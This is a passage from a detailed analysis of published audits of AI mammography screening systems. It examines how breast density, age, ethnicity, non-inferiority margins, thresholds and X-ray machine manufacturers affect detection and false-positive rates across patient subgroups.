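Schurz and colleagues also tested what happens when the women used to set a threshold have a different mix of breast densities from the full population. Thresholds based only on densities C and D raised the false-positive rate in the full population by 44% to 80%, and those based only on A and B raised it by 4% to 36%. These results are hard to reconcile. The two groups together make up the whole population, so if one threshold is too low, the other should be too high. Leaving out only density D raised the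 rate by 27% to 35%, although density D supplied just 194 of the 7,790 examinations with cancer. The AUC results are more trustworthy than the size of these shifts.

### What "62% of missed cancers" means

Researchers at Duke University Medical Center ran nearly 400 tomosynthesis examinations through an AI system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Murphy reports in *How does breast density affect AI accuracy?* that the system missed 11% of cancers, and that 62% of the missed cancers were in dense breasts. The second figure means little unless we also know what share of all the cancers were in dense breasts.

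The miss rate in dense breasts is

overall miss rate × share of missed cancers in dense breasts ÷ share of all cancers in dense breasts

If dense breasts contained 62% of the cancers, the system missed 11% of those in both dense and non-dense breasts. If they contained 46%, as at Emory, it missed about 15% in dense breasts and 8% in non-dense ones. If they contained 75%, it missed 9% in dense breasts and 17% in non-dense ones.

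The three studies with full counts show that the share of missed cancers can be misleading. Here, "dense" means grades C and D, and the Emory figures come from rounded sensitivities.

| Population | Share of all cancers in dense breasts | Share of missed cancers in dense breasts | Miss rate, dense | Miss rate, non-dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 39% | 38% | 20% | 21% |
| Emory | 46% | 52% | 30% | 24% |
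| Korea | 87% | 91% | 34% | 22% |

In Korea, 91% of the missed cancers were in dense breasts, but this was mostly because dense breasts were common. The share of all cancers that were in dense breasts is missing, and the share of women with dense breasts is not a safe substitute. In Norway, 30% of examinations showed dense breasts, but women with dense breasts had 39% of the cancers.

Murphy reports that the Duke result held after adjustment for age, race and ethnicity. This makes a real link with density more likely, but it does not show how much higher the miss rate was in dense breasts.

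### Separating density from age

Adjusting for breast density means comparing younger and older women who have the same density. This can make the performance gap between age groups smaller or larger. In the invented example below, 70% of younger women and 30% of older women have dense breasts, and the same shares apply to women with cancer.

| | Younger women | Older women | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
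| Sensitivity, non-dense | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Sensitivity, dense | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Sensitivity, all | 69.5% | 75.5% | 6 points |
| False-positive rate, non-dense | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| False-positive rate, dense | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| False-positive rate, all | 6.8% | 9.2% | 2.4 points |

In this example, sensitivity depends only on breast density. Younger women have lower overall sensitivity because more of them have dense breasts, and the gap disappears after adjusting for density.

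False positives become more common with both age and density, but older women have less dense breasts, so the two effects partly cancel out. Adjusting for density widens the age gap from 2.4 points to 4. Adjusting for age does the same to the density gap if the two age groups are equal in size.

Age may help explain why false positive rates at Emory barely changed between densities B and D, since those rates are not adjusted for it. Women with dense breasts were probably younger on average, and the system flagged healthy younger women less often. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for density and still found lower odds of a false positive in younger women.

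Nearly all the women in the Korean screening cohort had dense breasts, so it offers a rough check on whether age is related to missed cancers when density varies little. The women whose cancers the AI found averaged 46.5 years old, and those whose cancers it missed averaged about 46.8. In the study by Ok Hee Woo's team, the women with missed cancers were more than five years younger than the others. Density could account for some of that difference. But the Korean cohort had few older women, and the AI missed only 47 cancers in it, so a modest effect of age could easily have gone unnoticed.

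Whether to adjust for density depends on the question. A woman of 45 needs to know how reliable a clear result is for women her age, and adjusting would hide the part of her disadvantage that comes from density. A developer trying to improve the system needs the adjusted figure to see whether anything besides density is involved. Adjustment also depends on accurate density grades, and the Korean radiologists and software graded thousands of women differently.

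### Conflicting results on ethnicity

Nguyen and colleagues chose cancer-free women so that several ethnic groups were well represented: 1,316 were White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic. Black women had 1.5 times the odds of a false-positive case score that White women had (interval 1.2 to 1.8), and Asian women had 0.7 times the odds (0.5 to 0.9). At these ratios, a system that flagged 7% of healthy White women would flag about 10% of healthy Black women and 5% of healthy Asian women of the same age and breast density.

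Brown-Mulry and colleagues found no such pattern at Emory:

| Group | Cancer-free examinations | False-positive rate | Cancers | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74,939 | 7% | 653 | 71% (67–74) | 0.91 |
| White | 70,091 | 7% | 619 | 77% (73–80) | 0.92 |
| Asian | 8,536 | 8% | 61 | 69% (57–81) | 0.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4,772 | 7% | 27 | 70% (52–87) | 0.87 |

The audit included more than 70,000 healthy examinations in each of the two largest groups, so it would easily have detected a difference between 7% and 10%. The false-positive rate was slightly higher for Asian women than for White women, the opposite of Nguyen's result. Kelly and colleagues also found that Google's system somewhat overcalled Asian women in England, though mostly at thresholds outside the range used in their study.

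The findings on missed cancers are no clearer. Brown-Mulry and colleagues report no statistically significant difference by race, so the 6-point lower sensitivity in Black women than in White women may be due to chance. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) used images from the same hospitals, but its research model was about 21% more likely to miss an abnormality in White patients, with a borderline *p*-value of 0.050. The model classified small patches cut from mammograms, and some of the abnormalities were not cancer, so the result may not apply to cancer screening.

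Several differences between the Duke and Emory studies could explain their conflicting false-positive results. The studies used different AI systems and thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted for age and density, while the Emory figures are unadjusted. If Black and White women at Emory differed in age or density, equal unadjusted rates could hide a gap between Black and White women of similar age and density.

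The two studies also defined healthy women differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted only women with negative screens, while the Emory audit also counted women whom radiologists recalled and then cleared, including those with a benign biopsy. That audit left out many examinations with incomplete follow-up. Sampling similar numbers of women from each ethnic group should not by itself have created the gap at Duke, because the sampling within each group was random.

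Breast size is another possible explanation. Kwon and colleagues report an average breast area on the image of about 90 cm² in the Korean women they studied, and cite published figures of 130 to 155 cm² for White women and about 180 cm² for Black women. The odds of a false positive at Duke rose in the same order. A larger area gives software more places to find something suspicious, and the follow-up study by Barre and colleagues found that breast area affects a commercial system's performance. But breast size would not explain why Black and White women had the same false-positive rate at Emory.

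Only 4% of the patients in the Lunit system's training data were Black, compared with 46% of the examinations at Emory. Despite this difference, the false-positive rate at Emory was the same for Black and White women. Under-representation could have contributed to the lower sensitivity in Black women, but so could differences in their tumours, and the audit cannot separate the two. The training percentages may also describe only the American patients, because White, Hispanic and Black patients add up to 98% even though 13% of the examinations came from South Korea.

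Density complicates comparisons by ethnicity as well as by age. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026) notes that Asian women have denser breasts than White women even after adjustment for age and body mass index. *A systematic literature review on mammography* (2025) reports that breast cancer appears about a decade earlier in Asia than in Western countries. A raw performance difference between Asian and White women may therefore partly reflect differences in both age and density.

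### Newer studies from Asia and Latin America

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the evidence to more populations, but few of them measure a performance gap. The largest is AI-STREAM, in which Korean radiologists read each mammogram alone and then again with Lunit's software. Two-thirds of the women had dense breasts, according to Hall (2025), in *Multicenter Mammography Study Shows Greater Than 10 Percent Increase*. *Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management* reports that, among 24,543 women, the software raised the cancer detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, or about 17 extra cancers, without significantly changing the recall rate. These overall figures do not show how many of the extra cancers were in women with dense breasts.

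*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026) tested a system on women in Japan, 65% of whom had dense breasts. Sensitivity was 84% and specificity 89% after the researchers excluded lesions that radiologists found hard to identify. That exclusion would remove tumours masked by dense tissue, so the result doesn't show that the system works well in dense breasts. *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* (2025) describes a system built specifically for Japanese women and reports consistent accuracy at all densities. This is encouraging, but the system classifies lesions and still needs testing on ordinary screening examinations with follow-up.

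Murillo-Ortiz, Padierna and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, tested a commercial system on mammograms from 2,390 Mexican women. It had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 70%, measured against the judgement of two radiologists. If dense tissue hid a tumour from both radiologists and the AI found it, that would count as a false positive. The system flagged 840 women, while the radiologists flagged 257. Without follow-up, nobody can tell how many of the additional flags were correct.

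### Missing records and broad categories

Many audits cannot examine ethnicity because nobody recorded it. The Swedish MASAI trial did not collect it, and Schurz and colleagues list ethnicity among the factors they did not investigate. Mathur and colleagues point out that few of the open mammography datasets used to develop AI report race or ethnicity, so developers may be unable to check for a performance gap before they sell a product.

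*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses 306,839 examinations from three centres in the British ARIES study. Only the London centre supplied ethnicity data, and 17% of its examinations lacked it, so ethnicity was missing for 49% of the full dataset. The ethnicity results therefore describe one part of London, while the results by age and density cover all three regions.

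Missing records can also distort a comparison if the women without them differ from the rest, as the London study by Warren and colleagues suggests they do. Women whose ethnicity was "not specified" made up 7.6% of the participants but had 83 of the 723 cancers (11.5%). In this group, sensitivity was 6 percentage points lower with AI as the second reader than with two human readers (interval −12.7 to 0.6). The difference may be due to chance, but excluding these women from an audit would have hidden it.

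Broad ethnic categories can also hide differences between the groups they combine. ARIES combined 33,505 examinations of Asian women, 19,273 of Black women and 12,282 of women with mixed or other ethnicity into one "non-White" group. If a system flagged 7% of healthy White women and 7% of healthy women in the mixed or other group, and Nguyen's odds ratios applied to Asian and Black women, it would flag 5% of healthy Asian women and 10% of healthy Black women. The average for the "non-White" group would be 6.9%, almost the same as for White women, so the audit would report no gap even though Black women had twice the false-positive rate of Asian women.

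Studies usually combine groups because they have too few cancers to analyze each group separately. If the detection rate for the whole "non-White" group, 8.0 per 1,000, applied to each subgroup, the ARIES data would include about 270 screen-detected cancers in Asian women and 150 in Black women. Both numbers are below the roughly 330 per group needed to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity. But false positive rates are measured in women without cancer, and the study had enough of them to report these rates separately for each group.

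"Asian" is a broad label that in Britain often refers to people with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while American studies also include many women of Chinese, Korean or Filipino descent. Nguyen and Kelly may have reached opposite results for Asian women partly because they studied different populations under the same label. Recording more specific groups would let researchers check this, and they could still combine groups that are too small to analyze separately.

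## Comparing AI with human readers in each subgroup

No large study has found an age, density or ethnic group whose screening clearly got worse when AI joined or replaced human readers. But most of these studies tested only whether AI fell short of current practice by more than a set margin, and few included many women under 50.

### What a non-inferiority margin allows

The 5-point margin described earlier is absolute, meaning it applies to the difference in percentage points between AI and the readers. A margin can also be relative, applying to the ratio of AI's result to the readers' result. With a relative margin of 5%, AI passes if the whole confidence interval for that ratio lies above 0.95.

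Suppose readers find 48% of cancers, a typical figure when follow-up lasts 39 months. With a 5-point margin, AI could pass with a sensitivity just above 43%, finding about a tenth fewer cancers than readers do. With a relative margin of 5%, it could pass at 45.6%, finding a twentieth fewer. The table shows how far performance could fall in four studies before reaching the limit.

| Study | Measure | Without AI | Margin | Limit | Share of detected cancers lost at the limit |
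|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberije and colleagues | Cancers found per 1,000 | 8.1 | 5%, relative | 7.7 | 5% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.7 | 10%, relative | 5.1 | 10% |
| Warren and colleagues | Sensitivity, two readers | 48.0% | 5 points, absolute | 43.0% | 10% |
| Kelly and colleagues | Sensitivity, first reader | 43.7% | 5 points, absolute | 38.7% | 11% |

An absolute margin allows a larger relative loss in groups where readers do worse. At the British site that Payne and colleagues studied, readers found 61% of cancers in the younger women and 73% in the older women. A loss of 5 percentage points would equal 8% of the cancers found in the younger group and 7% of those found in the older group.

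For false positives, the same margin is very loose. The two human readers in the London study had a specificity of 96.5%, so AI could have raised the false-positive rate from 3.5% to almost 8.5% and still passed. It lowered the rate slightly instead. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller margin for specificity because the study included so many women without cancer.

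Testing each subgroup separately makes an AI system more likely to fail at least one test by chance. If a study had 80% power in each of eight independent groups, a system exactly as good as the readers would pass in all eight only 17% of the time. The failure in England's most deprived areas, where AI had higher measured sensitivity than the readers, was probably due to chance.

AI that performs at least as well as human readers in every age group can still have a wider age gap than they do, because it may only match them in younger women but far outperform them in older women.

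### A simulated AI reader in three English centres

Oberije and colleagues used examinations from the ARIES study, carried out in North London, Devon and Gateshead from 2017 to 2021, to simulate two ways of using DeepHealth's software in double reading. When the AI is a "supporting reader", its opinion replaces the second reader's whenever it agrees with the first reader. In the triage version, its opinion replaces the second reader's only when both the AI and the first reader consider the examination normal. In both versions, if the AI and the first reader disagree, the examination goes to the second human reader and normal double reading follows.

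The table shows cancers found per 1,000 examinations with the AI as a supporting reader. The triage version's results were within 0.1 per 1,000 of these figures.

| Group | Human double reading | With AI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 | −1.3% |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 | −1.6% |
| Density A and B | 7.6 | 7.5 | −1.7% |
| Density C and D | 8.9 | 8.8 | −1.1% |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 | −2.4% |
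| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 | −1.5% |

Every group passed the test with a relative margin of 5%. Positive predictive value rose in every group, the overall recall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and the human reading workload fell by about 40%. The largest relative loss was among White women, so these results do not suggest that AI put non-White women as a whole at a disadvantage.

The simulation's design helps explain why the losses were so small. The simulated pathway loses a cancer mainly when the first reader and the AI both miss it but the second reader caught it. If only the AI misses a cancer, the examination still goes to the second reader because the first reader flagged it. This is a cautious way of using the AI, so the software could be much less sensitive in one age group without causing a large drop in detection.

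The design also hides most of the AI's possible benefit, because nobody had investigated the women whom only the AI flagged. On its own, the system flagged 41% of interval cancers overall and 47% in dense breasts, the highest share in any group. Using results from other sites, Oberije and colleagues estimate that adding AI as an extra reader would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. That would easily outweigh the loss of 0.1, but the simulation does not demonstrate the gain.

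The broad age bands are a more serious weakness. The data included 13,403 examinations of women aged 49 or younger, but the main comparison combined them with nearly 150,000 examinations of women in their fifties. If readers found 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the youngest women, those women had about 67 of the roughly 1,010 cancers in the under-60 group. If the simulated pathway had missed half of those 67 and lost none among women in their fifties, the whole group would have lost only about 3% of its cancers and probably still passed. The actual loss in the under-60 group was about 13 cancers, and the combined figure would be the same even if all 13 had been in women under 50.

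### Replacing the second reader

Kelly and colleagues first compared Google's system on its own with the first human reader, using archived mammograms from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five English screening services. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the reader found 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%), but well within the non-inferiority margin. They found no systematic disparity by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, and the AI's advantage in sensitivity was clearest in women over 65.

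Kelly and colleagues checked the AI's calibration, meaning whether the same score corresponds to the same chance of cancer in every group. The AI somewhat overcalled women aged 50 to 59, giving them higher scores than women in other groups with the same chance of cancer. This was mostly visible at thresholds above those used in the study. Even so, the AI's specificity was significantly higher than the first reader's for women aged 50 to 54.

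The AI can overcall women in their fifties compared with women in their sixties and still cause fewer false alarms than the reader it replaces. This is possible because many women of 50 to 54 are attending for the first time, and human readers recall many more women at a first screen than at later ones. The first reader wanted to recall 11.8% of first-time attenders, while the AI flagged 7.1%.

Kelly and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. The number of cancers that at least one reader flagged rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the centre's arbitration rules. The researchers could not tell from archived decisions how many of these cancers human arbitrators would have accepted.

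Warren and colleagues answered that question for two of the London centres by having 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases in pairs. The readers saw the current and earlier mammograms, the first reader's notes and, where the AI was the second reader, the boxes it drew. In the table, a cancer counts as found before arbitration if either reader flagged the examination.

| Cancers | Number | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
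|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Arbitration removed most of the sensitivity gained by using AI, reducing the gain from almost 10 percentage points to 1.2. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI flags, including 28 of the roughly 37 interval cancers that the system had flagged. They had good reason to overrule some of them, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded tumour location. They also rejected 74% of the AI's false alarms, which kept specificity high.

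Younger women had the most to gain from those extra flags because interval cancers make up a larger share of their cancers. Three-quarters of the correct flags that arbitrators overruled were in women with earlier images, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with AI. Arbitrators may have discounted flags when they saw no change since the last screen. If so, they may overrule fewer correct flags at a first screen, which would favour the youngest women.

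Warren and colleagues found no notable difference between the two pathways in any age band, though most of their subgroups were too small to test reliably. Human arbitration also made the pathways more alike. The result supports using AI with human arbitration, but it provides little evidence about whether the software alone reads mammograms equally well at every age.

### Trials and live programmes

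Only a live study can show what happens when an AI flag leads to further tests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI, Transpara version 1.7, determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

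The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI met the relative non-inferiority margin of 20% because the upper end of the confidence interval was just below 1.20. A large increase in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces them.

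Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (*p* = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues describe the gain in sensitivity as consistent across age and breast density. The trial included many women in their forties, as a quarter of the participants were younger than about 46.5 and the median age was just under 54.

Even a trial of this size has limited power within age groups. The published rates imply roughly 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If a fifth of these cancers were in women under 50, the confidence interval around a 7-point gain in those women would be about ±13 points. A result described as "consistent" could therefore be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 20.

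*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. If a tenth of the cancers were in such breasts, the interval around that 11-point gain would be about ±21 points, so the result, though encouraging, is very uncertain.

The gain also depended on the type of cancer, and appeared only in invasive cancers. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that sensitivity for non-invasive cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. The overall gain could therefore be slightly smaller for women in their forties, because a larger share of their screen-detected cancers are non-invasive.

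The German study by Eisemann and colleagues was larger but not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations that the AI had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. The table shows the estimated rates per 1,000 women.

| Age | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI | Change (95% interval) | Recalls without AI | Recalls with AI |
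|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | 5.1 | 5.7 | +12.1% (−3.6 to +30.5) | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| 60 to 69 | 6.5 | 7.9 | +22.6% (+5.5 to +42.4) | 27.4 | 28.5 |

Both age groups are well within the 10% margin. The gain was statistically significant only in the older women, but this does not show that they benefited more, because the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from a 12% smaller effect in the older group to a 35% larger one. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that programmes can use AI for the full screening population. That is reasonable for women aged 50 to 69, the only ages they studied.

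The largest American evidence comes from *Equitable Impact of an AI-driven Breast Cancer Screening Workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2025). The ASCO Post reports that the study included more than 579,000 women at 109 imaging sites, over 150,000 of them Black. The AI could send a suspicious scan to a second expert for review. Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports that cancer detection rose 22.7% among women with dense breasts.

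The AI added a review to the usual single reading instead of replacing the human reader. That makes a loss of detection unlikely in any group, and the result does not apply to programmes that want to remove a reader. The comparison scans, 370,692 in total, were read without the AI workflow, so differences between the women in the two sets could also have affected the detection rates.

Developers took part in much of this research. Google staff co-wrote both London papers, Vara employees helped write the German one, and ARIES has authors from Kheiron Medical Technologies and DeepHealth. Their involvement makes choices such as thresholds and age bands more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong. In ARIES, for example, the researchers tested several threshold settings for each workflow and presented the one they chose to balance clinical and operational benefits. MASAI had public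 and charitable funding, and its sensitivity results by age and density were planned secondary outcomes.

### Matching readers can preserve their gaps

An AI system that only matches human readers keeps their existing gaps. Oberije and colleagues report that human double reading and the AI workflows showed the same disparities. Under human reading, the positive predictive value of recall was 12.8% in women under 60 and 26.2% in older women. Cancer is less common in younger women, which explains part of the difference. But these figures also imply about 42 false alarms per 1,000 examinations in younger women and 29 in older women. The AI workflows reduced both numbers, but more than half of the gap between them remained.

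Oberije and colleagues reply that neither people nor AI should be expected to produce equal outcomes in every group, because biological differences, such as in breast density, may make that impossible. They argue that a programme should check that AI does not systematically lower performance in any group compared with standard care.

Performing at least as well as human readers in each subgroup is a sensible minimum requirement for AI that replaces a reader. A programme that rejected AI because of a gap that human readers share could deny every group a benefit without helping the worse-off group.

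But the argument from biology does not show how much of a particular gap is unavoidable. For example, based on rates reported by Kelly and colleagues, the first reader recalled 11.8% of first-time attenders and about 4.5% of returning women, while the AI flagged 7.1% and about 6.4%, respectively. The AI read the same mammograms, so differences in the breasts themselves cannot explain most of the human gap. A likelier cause is the lack of earlier images at a first screen. The AI never uses earlier images, so its rates for the two groups were closer, although it flagged more returning women than the reader did.

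The Swedish results for extremely dense breasts also suggest that a gap present in human reading is not necessarily permanent. Sensitivity in this group was about 14 percentage points below the overall figure with ordinary reading and 9 points below it with AI, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap narrowed.

### When the threshold no longer fits

The silent run of Google's system in London covered 9,266 new examinations at 12 screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold at each of the two screening services using mammograms from about 2016, and they reviewed the results after about two weeks.

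| Service | Period | Women flagged by AI | Women flagged by first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the reset | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | After the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | Before the reset | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | After the reset | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. Raising the threshold brought the AI within the 2-point limit at service 1, but at service 2 it still flagged over 5 points more women than the first reader.

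The unchanged AUC indicates that the system still ranked examinations well, but its scores no longer matched the old threshold. Kelly and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the eight-year lag, during which the centres introduced newer X-ray machines. Human readers had also become more specific, which widened the difference between their flag rates and the AI's.

An audit on old images can therefore show fairly well how a system ranks cases but poorly predict how many women in each age group it will flag. The size of an age gap can also change with new machines. In the earlier invented example, a single threshold gave a false-positive rate of 7% in younger women and 12% in older women, with sensitivities of 50% and 76%. If new machines raised everyone's score by 0.3, the false-positive rates would become 12% and 18%, and the sensitivities 62% and 84%. Calculated from unrounded rates, the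 gap in false positives would grow from 5 points to 7, while the gap in sensitivity would shrink from 26 points to 22.

Resetting the threshold would undo such a change only if scores had shifted by the same amount in every group. If more of the younger women attended sites with new machines, a single new threshold could not restore the old results for both age groups. In London, the reset also raised the threshold. The archive study had found more overcalling of women in their fifties and of Asian women at higher thresholds, so the earlier finding of no disparity at the original thresholds needs checking at the new ones.

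Part of that check is quick. If half of the 5,588 women screened after the reset were in their fifties, that would be enough to estimate their flag rate to within about 1 percentage point. A programme could repeat this comparison after every change of threshold, software or equipment.

Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. The live phase included only 73 screen-detected cancers, and three months of follow-up was too short to capture most interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues say that two months of data were not enough for a conclusive fairness analysis. Until more cancers accumulate, a programme has to rely on archived cases. An audit of those cases is more informative if it uses recent images from the programme's current machines and reports each age group's sensitivity across a range of thresholds, so that the results still apply if the threshold changes.

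## Finding failures that standard subgroups hide

An audit by age, breast density and ethnicity can only find gaps between those groups. Some of the largest gaps in published studies are between types of cancer or models of X-ray machine, which a screening programme may never think to compare. Researchers have found these gaps by splitting results more finely, studying individual mistakes, searching automatically for weak groups and monitoring systems after installation.

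### Results by finding and cancer type

Radiologists describe mammograms in standard terms. A mass is a lump, and calcifications are specks of calcium. An asymmetry is an area of tissue with no match in the other breast, and architectural distortion is tissue pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible lump. In the Emory tomosynthesis audit, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in every age band and did not differ significantly by race. Brown-Mulry and colleagues found much larger differences when they split the results by cancer type and finding:

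| Cancers | Number | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,368 | 73% | 7% | 0.91 |
| Invasive | 914 | 83% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Non-invasive | 454 | 55% | 7% | 0.85 |
| With a mass | 236 | 85% | 13% | 0.93 |
| With an asymmetry | 538 | 78% | 10% | 0.92 |
| With architectural distortion | 214 | 83% | 19% | 0.90 |
| With calcifications | 627 | 66% | 18% | 0.80 |

The AUC of 0.80 for calcifications is not directly comparable with the 0.85 for non-invasive cancers. The figures by cancer type compare cancers with all cancer-free examinations, while the figures by finding use only cancer-free examinations with the same finding. Harmless calcifications often look suspicious, so they are harder to tell apart from cancer than cancer-free examinations in general.

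The system's sensitivity was 66% for cancers with calcifications and 80% for those without, a gap of 14 percentage points (interval about 9 to 19). Sensitivity was 28 points lower for non-invasive cancers than for invasive ones, nearly three times the gap between the youngest and oldest women. The system did worse on non-invasive cancers of every grade, including the high-grade ones that Kelly and colleagues class as higher risk.

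A woman cannot use these figures to judge her own result, because nobody knows at screening what type of cancer she might have. But the figures can help a radiologist, who can often see calcifications and could give less weight to a low AI score when they are present.

This kind of breakdown depends on the findings radiologists recorded. They recorded only five for the 105 interval cancers, so the audit cannot show which kinds of cancer both radiologists and the AI miss.

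### What adjustment changed in the Emory patch analysis

Age, density and the type of finding are related, so a simple comparison can attribute the effect of one to another. In *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography*, Zhang, Brown-Mulry and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these effects. They trained a model on two-dimensional mammograms from Emory to distinguish small patches radiologists had marked as abnormal from random patches of normal tissue. The test set had 6,142 abnormal patches and 7,248 normal ones, and the AUC was 0.975. Only 175 patches came from cancers, so the results mainly describe how well the model recognises abnormalities of any kind.

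The researchers first compared groups one characteristic at a time, then used logistic regression to adjust for the other characteristics. The table shows some of the results.

| Comparison | Error | Adjusted odds ratio | *p* before adjustment | *p* after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60–70 and under 50 | Missed abnormality | 0.82 | <0.001 | 0.16 |
| Black and White patients | Missed abnormality | 0.88 | <0.001 | 0.25 |
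| Architectural distortion and none | Missed abnormality | 2.58 | 0.58 | <0.001 |
| Age 60–70 and under 50 | False positive | 0.87 | <0.001 | 0.28 |
| Density D and density A | False positive | 3.86 | 0.015 | <0.001 |

After adjustment, neither false positives nor false negatives differed significantly by age. Dense tissue still raised the odds of a false positive, and architectural distortion raised the odds of a false negative.

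The adjustment does not explain all of this. The first comparisons used *t*-tests that treated 200 samples drawn from the same test set as independent observations. Drawing more samples this way can make even a trivial difference statistically significant, so some of the age gaps that disappeared may never have been convincing. The problem with architectural distortion was also visible before adjustment. The model recognised 81% of distortions and about 94% of the other findings, which is hard to reconcile with a *p*-value of 0.58.

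The odds ratios are also more reliable than the published risk ratios. The model missed about 7% of abnormal patches, so an odds ratio of 2.58 should correspond to a risk ratio of about 2.3, but the paper gives 1.04. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, the version published in 2025, repeats this figure. Its estimate that the model was 21% more likely to miss an abnormality in White patients has the same problem, since the underlying odds ratio corresponds to about 30%, still with borderline significance.

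The patch model recognised 94% of calcifications, so they were not a weakness in this analysis. This fits Brown-Mulry and colleagues' suggestion that tomosynthesis, which can show small calcifications less clearly than an ordinary mammogram, contributes to the low sensitivity in their audit. The support is weak because the patch model did not have to find the calcifications in a whole breast.

### Differences between X-ray machines

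Manufacturers of mammography machines process images differently, so an AI system may give similar breasts different scores. In the Swedish VAI.B data, Schurz and colleagues found that all three AI systems had a significantly higher AUC on images from Philips machines than on images from GE machines. They also set each system's threshold on one manufacturer's images and applied it to the other's. The table gives the range of relative changes across the three systems.

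| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | GE | −33% to −13% | −78% to −39% |
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

If a system with the correct threshold flagged 5% of healthy women, a 442% increase would raise that share to 27%. This mismatch had the largest effect of any the researchers tested, including those in age and density.

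Splitting results by manufacturer can still be too coarse. The AI systems performed significantly differently in two of the Swedish regions that both used GE machines, possibly because the models and software versions differed. In England, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system performed about equally well on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. The flag rates of 10.9% and 6.3% mentioned earlier came from two Hologic models, the newer Selenia Dimensions (4,692 women) and the older Lorad Selenia (77,840 women).

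Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared three machines in a Swiss screening programme. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, a commercial system, on 22,673 mammograms of women aged 50 to 69. The table shows the results with one threshold for all machines and with a separate threshold for each. Cancers include those diagnosed within a year of a negative screen.

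| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Mean age | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Median AI score (out of 100) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Sensitivity, one threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity, one threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Sensitivity, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity, separate thresholds | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
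| Sensitivity of double reading | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With one threshold for all images, sensitivity was about 25 percentage points lower on Philips images than on those from the other two manufacturers combined. The interval is wide, at roughly 8 to 42 points, because the Philips images included only 35 cancers, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Human readers found 33 of those 35 cancers, so the images contained enough information. Separate thresholds recovered only part of the loss, and even that gain may be overestimated because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used for testing.

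In Switzerland, the system gave Philips images unusually low scores, but the Swedish threshold results imply that Philips images scored higher than GE images there. The problem therefore seems to come from particular combinations of software and machine. An iCAD executive told the Swiss researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the Swiss result, but iCAD has not published the details.

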